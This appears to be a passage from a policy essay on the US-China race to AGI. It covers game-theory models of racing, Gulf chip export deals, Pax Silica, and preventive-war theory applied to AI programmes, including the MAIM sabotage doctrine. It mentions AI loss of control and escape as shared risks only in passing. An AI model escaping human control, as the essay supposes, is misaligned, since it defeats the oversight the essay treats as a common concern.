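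Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one then develops AGI. The winner receives a payoff A, and the loser receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology afterwards. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

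RAND leaves the payoffs as letters, but made-up numbers show how the game works. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, the shared cost is 10, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a one-in-four chance of winning. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the home country's first.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Home country keeps to baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
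| Home country accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Accelerating raises the home country's payoff from 60 to 70 if the rival holds back, and from 30 to 50 if the rival also accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back.

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. Abraham and colleagues show that racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that neither country would want to change alone, when

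(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is more than the cost of 10. If the cost rises to 30, the inequality reverses. Two restrained countries still get 60 each, but a country that accelerates alone now gets only 50, so each prefers to hold back if the other does too. However, mutual racing, at 30 each, is still an equilibrium, because a country that held back while its rival raced would get 10. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and a wrong guess about the rival's intentions is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. One technology can also involve more than one game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that building nuclear weapons might be a prisoner's dilemma, but treats using them, when each side can destroy the other, as a separate game.

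In the model, a government whose rival has already sped up does better by speeding up too, at every value of c. This result is the model's main support for matching, and it depends on the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no danger, because both countries bear the full cost once either accelerates. If a second racer instead added 25 to the cost in the version where it is 30, racing back would be worth 5 and holding back 10, so the country should hold back even against a racing rival. The RAND researchers acknowledge that a change of this kind would alter the strategies.

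They also assume that one side wins outright. With a lead as short as America's current one, the follower might get AGI soon afterwards and enjoy most of its benefits. If losing were worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.25 × 20 = 5, and restraint would become stable even at the original cost of 10. A short lead is worth racing for only if the leader can turn it into a permanent advantage. Mateusz doubts that this is easy, pointing to American failures against far weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

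In a longer version of the game, the countries invest every round, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does they earn something, for example from ordinary AI products. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant, provided it earns at least slightly more in the meantime than accelerating alone. With the numbers in the table and a 10% chance of AGI each round, restraint has to earn only about 1.1 more per round. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 10 more. Believing that AGI is only months away therefore makes cooperation harder when the dangers are also closest. If accelerating is more profitable even before AGI arrives, as it may well be for companies selling AI, distance alone doesn't help, and restraint depends on the threat that the other side will retaliate by accelerating permanently.

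*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China but is more pessimistic. Cooperation would give both countries the highest growth, but in Root's model they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. The outlook improves only when the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous AI, which could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play makes the outcome worse here but better in the other RAND model, so a government shouldn't rely on time alone to ease a race. In both papers, restraint depends on the two sides fearing a common danger enough.

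### Safety standards

If every country matches the least cautious one, safeguards could weaken everywhere. Mateusz adds that a race may be self-fulfilling. He found in early 2025 that China's leaders seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in AGI, but he thought an all-out American programme might change their minds. By contrast, Sarah Kreps discusses how accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable, in a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

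Supporters of matching reply that a country without frontier AI will have no say in how others build it. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards among the likely rewards of being first. The argument has some merit. The EU can set conditions for AI products sold in Europe, but it has much less control over a model that a foreign company or army keeps for its own use, which might be more dangerous. A country with leading developers can regulate them directly and has something to offer in a negotiation. But a government that drops its testing rules to catch up will find it hard to persuade others to adopt them.

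The answer therefore depends on which rules a government loosens. Skipping tests on an AI model might make it more likely to escape control, but approving a power line faster doesn't. RAND's model combines these two kinds of loosening by defining acceleration as a strategy that gives less priority to safety. Many of the measures in the White House paper concern construction, energy and taxes.

American legislators have tried to separate speeding up AI development from loosening the rules on it. In June 2026 a bipartisan House group proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe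 models*). A law like that could spare developers from following dozens of different state rules while still regulating them. But by late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Voters who refuse

Voters in a democracy may not let their government speed up AI development, though the case for matching a rival assumes that it can. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought it was too fast, so the result doesn't just reflect dislike of the president.

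President Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Many Americans don't seem to share his priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people polled said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI. However, the poll was not taken during a crisis, and a foreign breakthrough on the scale of Sputnik might change people's answers.

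In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a CNBC count relayed by Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

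Towns that hold such votes probably have more opposition than most, so their near-unanimous results overstate national opposition. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, a poll in October found 71% of people in favour of a temporary ban on new ones.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns about data centers, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution. These concerns have little to do with a race to AGI. A government might win over some of these voters by making the companies pay for new power plants or by sharing the revenue with the towns. Telling them that China is ahead may persuade fewer of them, because the benefits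 of national power are spread across the country while the noise and higher bills stay local.

A developer turned away by one town can try the next, so local bans may move construction more than they reduce it. Even permissive places can tighten their rules. In Texas, the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium on data centres until legislators could pass restrictions, and the new senator wants to end the sales-tax exemption. If enough American communities restrict construction, some of it will probably go abroad, to countries where residents have less power to stop it.

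## Drawing the newcomer into one's own bloc

Some of the data centres that American towns reject could go to the Gulf. The United States has chosen to supply Gulf governments with chips under certain conditions instead of trying to stop them from building data centres. In such a bargain, the larger state's companies own or run many of the data centres. The newcomer accepts inspections, follows the larger state's export rules and limits its ties to that state's rival.

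The main argument for such a deal is that refusing chips to a country may not keep it weak. A state that cannot buy American chips has a reason to finance Chinese ones, and American officials then learn less about what it is building. A partner lets inspectors in, and its growth adds to the bloc's computing power. The deal suits a haven or a host better than a great-power rival, which would be very unlikely to let a competitor's companies run its data centres. The deal also depends on what a rival supplier can offer. China is short of advanced chips itself, so for now it would struggle to promise several hundred thousand to another country, and the United States can demand a lot in return for its own.

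### What the larger state could take back

Each part of such a deal gives the larger state something to withdraw later. The timings in this table are inferences from how data centres work, though in 2026 Washington showed, with Claude models, how quickly it can stop foreign access to a model.

| What the larger state controls | How it could withdraw it | When the host would feel it |
|---|---|---|
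| Access to AI models | Order developers to block foreign users | Within hours |
| Cloud operators | Have the companies running the site lock accounts and recall staff | Within days |
| Spare parts and software updates | Blacklist the host's firms | Over months, as faults build up |
| Licences for new chips | Refuse shipments, or let an approval lapse | At the next delivery, then over years as installed chips age |
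| Ownership of the equipment | Sue, or seize the host's assets elsewhere | After years, if at all |

The quickest measures are the hardest to use. Cutting off American services to a partner's hospitals and banks overnight would cost American companies sales and alarm every other partner. Stopping new chip shipments is milder, but the host can keep using the chips it already has while it looks for another supplier. Owning the machines matters most while relations are good, because the owner decides who may rent them. In a serious dispute, the owner's control depends on whether the host's courts will enforce it.

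### The Gulf agreements

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned as the largest outside the United States. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes its main project, Stargate UAE, as a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms. Saudi Arabia's deals run through Humain, a government-backed AI company. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, at least seventeen times as many.

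The United States gave the UAE much freer access to advanced AI chips in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42 and a list of American companies receive the chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American companies. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. An approved company may also need one if it serves Chinese customers, because US rules on who uses a chip and for what still apply.

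G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their exemption. The law firm Steptoe's briefing, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, explains that the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies do become American, G42, the UAE's leading AI company, will be subject to US law.

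The official reasons for the rule are partly political. The Commerce Department cites the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. The department, which keeps an export control officer in the UAE, also praises the country's export controls. But Freifeld points out that the UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

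Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that sensitive technology might reach China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, which she called "the Trump crypto company". American officials had disagreed over earlier licences for G42 because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate. The exemption may please the UAE, but it ends the licence reviews in which American officials asked who would use the chips.

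Qatar has a quota instead of an exemption. It can receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. Earlier deals in the region also carry strict security requirements. Israel may get a similar number, since Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips there by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

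The Gulf states have so far built much less than they have announced. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of computing at the Abu Dhabi campus. That is 4% of the planned five gigawatts, and Khazna was only beginning to test the site's equipment before customers use it. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

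Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme to deploy around 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts, starting by the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. At the same ratio of chips to power, Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts would run about 64,000 chips. Most published figures are for chips that Washington has authorised or companies plan to buy, so the number already operating in the Gulf is uncertain.

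Iran has complicated these plans by naming the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. The UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026). Khazna also mentioned preparations for the campus's next phase in its December announcement, so it is unclear how far the UAE will disperse the campus. Scattered sites would be harder to destroy but would give American inspectors more places to check.

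### Pax Silica

The Gulf deals are part of a wider American effort to organise friendly countries around the AI supply chain. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate work on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. Its founding declaration is not legally binding. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

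By August 2026, the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. Members that joined after the launch include Qatar, the UAE, India, Germany, Sweden, the Philippines, Argentina and Kazakhstan (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan, home of TSMC, had only guest status at the founding summit.

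In November 2026 a smaller group, the United States and nine partners, made a further commitment by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) reports that the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which AI technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposes five working groups on matters such as supply chains and security. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Neither the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, nor the EU signed. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the group "an exclusive small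 circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

Membership in the bloc does not protect a country from American controls. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* on the remote-access rule and its new licence requirement for Singapore.

A government may also accept terms that many of its citizens reject. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). In May, a Philippine official said that the United States wanted the zone to operate under American law and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said the aim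 was to give investors legal certainty.

### Selling chips to the rival

Some Americans apply similar reasoning to China itself. The dependence that Jensen Huang wants to preserve comes largely from software, because many AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and would have to rewrite and retest some of their work to use Huawei's chips. As long as Nvidia can sell to Chinese companies, they have less reason to do that work, and Huawei gets fewer of the customers whose revenue and feedback would help it improve. A ban on these sales forces the companies to help build the alternative, which China could later export. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the same case on CNBC in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology.

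Hawks reply that a chip can train a military model as soon as it arrives, whether or not its owner depends on the supplier. If the next year or two will decide the race, the computing power a buyer gains now matters more than any later dependence. They also doubt that the dependence would last. China's government wants its own chip industry however many Nvidia chips its companies can buy, and it can tell those companies to buy Chinese. American sales would then help China's AI developers while its chip makers catch up.

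Dependence gives the seller leverage only if withdrawing the product hurts the buyer, and a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working after sales stop. Renting gives more leverage, because the operator can cut off a customer the same day. Yet in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way to some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and in November it restricted renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. One possible reason is that many of the companies renting out those chips were not American, so Washington could not count on them to cut anyone off. Huang's argument is stronger for the Gulf states, which have no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei.

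### The smaller state's choices

A middle power is a state with some economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer of its own. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Anton Leicht argues that such countries risk suffering AI's harms while missing most of its benefits. Criminals anywhere can use AI against them, and foreign competitors can use it to undercut their exporters. But middle powers cannot be sure of getting the best models. American developers and officials worry about distillation, misuse and a shortage of computing power, and they can reduce all three by serving trusted American customers first.

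A two-month delay in getting new models is probably harmless for many uses. Leicht points to exceptions such as cyber defence and financial trading, where a model has to beat the opponent's. He thinks the advantage could compound if American firms get every new model two months early. The countries left behind would still grow richer by today's standards, but they would have less and less to offer the leaders and little say in what the leaders did.

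Leicht thinks a country that tried to defend itself by building its own AI industry would make matters worse. Its government might begin by favouring domestic models in its own purchases and then raise barriers against American ones. Local firms would pay more for weaker AI, lose customers abroad and ask for protection themselves, so the barriers would spread. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. An ageing European country would be trying to rejoin a world economy that was growing faster than its own.

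A group of allied democracies could build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, which they could afford between them. He doubts that their treasuries would pay for a project with no clear way to earn the money back, especially one that needs American chips.

Leicht openly assumes that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will take most of the gains. He is less certain that the most advanced models will keep a distinct advantage, which matters because a hospital or factory loses little by using free models if they stay about four months behind the best. But he expects followers to find it harder to keep up as computing costs rise, and he thinks Chinese companies are becoming less willing to publish their models.

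Middle powers can also bargain with supplies that AI developers need. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use. These supplies give a country influence only if it is prepared to restrict them. Even if the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales, chip factories would keep running on the machines they already had, so the restriction would take effect about as slowly as an American ban on new chips. The United States can also restrict ASML's sales itself, because the machines contain American technology. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, adds that the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power.

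A country with land and electricity could instead offer data-centre capacity in return for the same access to models that American customers get. Leicht favours making such deals with companies, because a company with billions of dollars invested in a country will lobby Washington on that country's behalf. The US government can still overrule the company, so the deal does not guarantee access.

Other countries hedge by keeping ties with both blocs. Singapore and Kazakhstan have joined both Pax Silica and its Chinese-led counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Hedging works as long as both blocs value these countries' cooperation, but American conditions on customers and remote access limit what they can do with China. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* suggests that South-East Asian states could get better terms by negotiating together. They might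 ask for technology transfer, factories that process their minerals, and notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models. A few months' notice would give a bank, for example, time to move to another model, though it would not prevent the cut-off.

### If the host seizes the site or changes sides

Hosting American-owned data centres adds little to a country's own AI capability, because the owner chooses the customers and controls the software. The host can still tax the data centres and sell them electricity, and its engineers learn to build and maintain large sites. Two-thirds of the chips in Qatar's deal are for such data centres. QAI's 100,000 chips are closer to a national capability, but QAI would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and few countries have many such people.

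The host country controls the land, the power supply and the police. It could threaten to switch off a site, which would hurt an American company that had moved much of its computing there. The more chips the United States places in a country, the more it depends on that country's goodwill.

No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so predicting what would follow a seizure is partly guesswork. The operator would probably lock the accounts at once and withhold the encryption keys that protect its models and its customers' data, but the host would still have the machines. Today's chips generally don't need the owner's permission to run, so skilled engineers could wipe the machines, install new software and perhaps have much of the site working within months. A state that seized 200,000 chips would have more computing power than almost any other middle power.

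After that, the lack of new chips and spare parts would start to matter. Russia's seizure of leased aircraft in 2022 is a rough analogy. When Western sanctions required foreign owners to take back several hundred planes, Russia kept most of them, and its airlines continued flying by stripping some for parts and buying other parts through intermediaries. But an airliner can be useful for 25 years, while an AI chip falls well behind newer ones within about five. A state that expects to need American technology for decades would therefore lose more than it gained from seizure. Seizure would be more tempting if the state expected the next two years to settle who leads, so the United States may have less leverage the faster AI advances.

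A host could also change sides more quietly, by keeping its American contracts while letting Chinese engineers or customers use some of the chips, which the identity checks and inspections are meant to catch. The United States could then stop supplying new chips, and the host would need China to replace them. China cannot easily do that now, but the threat of a cutoff will weaken as Chinese chips improve. The UAE has another reason to stay loyal, because it relies on the United States for protection against Iran, and China would find that protection much harder to replace than chips.

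## Stopping the programme by sabotage or force

A great-power rival would probably refuse a bargain over chips, and a haven could refuse too, or agree and then build in secret. A government that still fears what the programme will produce could sabotage or bomb its computers and power supply. A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack tries to hit an enemy who is about to strike. Arguments about preventive attacks on AI programmes rest mostly on formal models and analogies with nuclear weapons.

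### Why a rising state's promises may not be enough

War destroys things both sides want, so there should nearly always be a deal both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer concerns states whose power is growing. Such a state would rather avoid war while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer its rival generous terms. But no court or police force can hold it to those terms, and once it is stronger it can demand better ones. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while its own chances of winning are still good.

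Fearon argues that a declining state can attack without expecting an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans without invading Germany. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk it. The problem would arise even if the two governments understood each other perfectly and neither wanted conquest.

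A small example shows how large the change has to be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole prize in both. The declining state would win with probability p1 now or p2 later, and would lose c per period from war. Fighting now is therefore worth 2(p1 − c) to it.

If it accepts a deal instead, the most it can get today is 1, the whole prize. In the second period the rising state only has to offer what its rival could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c. So the declining state attacks, even when offered everything today, if

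2(p1 − c) > 1 + (p2 − c).

| Situation | p1 | c | p2 | Value of attacking now | Value of accepting everything today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Attack |
| Moderate decline | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| Slight decline against a weak haven | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.75 | Attack |

With a p1 of 0.8 and a c of 0.2, the break-even value of p2 is 0.4. (In the steep decline, the state's expected losses from a later war would exceed its expected gains, so it would do better to give up the prize and get 0 instead of −0.1. That raises the value of accepting to 1, which is still too little.) Against a weak haven, the stronger state attacks whenever p2 is below 0.85, so a drop of just over ten percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to make it attack. A small country could therefore provoke an attack with a much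 smaller gain than a great power could, because the attacker would expect small losses and a likely victory.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind results like these. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus the two sides preserve by not fighting. In his version of the preventive-war game, the contest goes on indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. A declining state that cares enough about the future attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an impending fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

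The moderate decline of 30 points in the table would then end in an attack. The two-period example makes peace look easier than it is, because an offer of everything today covers one of only two periods, while one year of generous terms is worth very little in a long contest.

Powell's condition also shows why a sudden gain is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. When power shifts gradually, the rising state can keep its rival satisfied with a concession at each step. The damage from war matters just as much as the speed of the shift. If war would destroy half of the prize, the required fall is more than 100 points, so no shift in power could make an attack worthwhile. Nuclear-armed great powers may well be in that position with each other.

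A rising state could also reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon points to "compensation" in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. Rising states sometimes accept demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes to avoid a war, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why they don't make such concessions more often. With AI, the equivalent might be sharing computing power or letting a foreign company run the data centres. A state can hand over chips fairly easily, but giving up the knowledge of how to train a better model is much harder because its engineers still have it.

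### Allies, owners and inspectors

The example has only two states. A real haven may have a protector, as the UAE does in the United States, and an attacker would have to count the protector's response as part of c. Foreign companies may also own many of the haven's data centres. Bombing a site in Abu Dhabi would destroy American equipment and could kill American staff, so c would be far higher than 0.05 for China. The United States would have little reason to bomb the site, because it could order the operators to lock the accounts. The model best fits a haven that owns its chips and has no powerful allies, but such a country would struggle to get many chips.

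The example also assumes that one war settles the matter, whereas an attack on a data centre may only delay the programme until engineers rebuild the site. A delay can still be valuable. In the steep decline, keeping p2 at 0.8 instead of letting it fall to 0.1 would be worth 0.6 to the declining state in the second period. Sabotage with an even chance of achieving that would be worth 0.3, before counting the risk of retaliation. A government might therefore try sabotage where it would never consider war.

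In the example, both sides also know exactly how far the balance of power will shift. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military. If others can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it has it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

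Their argument bears on the Iraq War of 2003, which the United States began over weapons programmes that turned out not to be active. The political scientist David Lake, whose account of that war they challenge, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He singled out the delay in their model between investing in weapons and benefiting from them, because it gives the other side time to attack.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could count the chips in them and make a mistaken attack less likely. They would find it harder to see what the chips are doing, or to notice a better training method that raises a country's abilities without new construction. A haven would also be harder to deter if its military strength is a by-product of getting rich, because a threat would have to persuade it to give up the wealth as well.

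### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assess the political consequences of continued rapid progress, without judging whether the technology will work as its developers expect. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of an attack, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

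Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid changes and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, other countries have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Leaders' beliefs matter even when they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that, in a series of RAND crisis exercises, participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

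Even a small shift in power can prompt a state to use force if it crosses a recognised line. Levy's *Preventive War* gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example, citing Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Governments have not agreed on such a line for AI.

**Effectiveness.** An attack is more tempting if it can do lasting damage. A programme that depends on two or three enormous data centres is a better target than one spread over dozens of sites, so Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". The UAE reportedly plans to split up its AI campus for the same reason, though its immediate worry is Iran. Even a very destructive attack would leave the rival with its engineers and any copies of its models stored elsewhere.

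The attacker has to expect retaliation, and perhaps a general war. It may also lose trade or destroy factories it depends on. In a conflict between the United States and China, the harm to the attacker would be enormous, but it might be small if the target were an isolated haven, which is why the two cases differ so much in the table.

**Inevitability.** Leaders who expect to fight a rival eventually may prefer to fight now. Burdette and Demelash also count as inevitability the expectation that a stronger rival will make intolerable demands, even if it never invades. A friendly country can grow much stronger without causing this fear. For example, the United States did not attack Britain or France to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

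Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The RAND edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks.

The worked example suggests that a haven on the verge of AGI may have more to fear from a country that already has AGI than from countries still behind the haven. The country with AGI may have better weapons and defences, which would make its p1 high and its c low, as in the haven row of the table. It also knows from experience what the technology can do. A country that is behind would have to start a war based on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger.

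The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also starts from Fearon's theory but is more pessimistic. It argues that there is a significant risk of an attack before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The risk depends largely on how bad life would be for the country left behind.

Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection thirty years after his original article, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could not test a plan to destroy every enemy weapon at once, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still avoid conquest, so it has less reason to attack now. Shulman's scenario, in which small drones sabotage the weapons, assumes that a disarming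 strike could work. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so they could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both from the technology industry, call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it could give the rival overwhelming power.

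Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore argue that superpowers won't wait to find out and "will act to disable threatening AI projects". If each side knows the other would do this, neither has much to gain from an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a crash American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They think it would typically end in extreme escalation, with everyone's death as the worst foreseeable outcome.

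MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue in which rivals answer any aggressive bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of terrible retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of damaging a project before anyone has used it. The threat of sabotage is less horrifying and perhaps easier to believe, but it requires a government to act on its judgment of what a project might become.

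The threatened measures range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that these threats have an advantage over ordinary racing because they slow both sides down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may end up in such a standoff by default, whether they sabotage each other or just hold back for fear of it. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

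MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and breaks the prediction into three steps, using China as the country that feels threatened. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay the American programme by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. Lowering all three guesses by ten points gives 15%, and raising them by ten gives 39%.

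### Whether the threat would work

Delaney also collects the main objections to MAIM and the answers to them, drawing partly on a reply by Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja and partly on his own reasoning. Another critique, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM compelling but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

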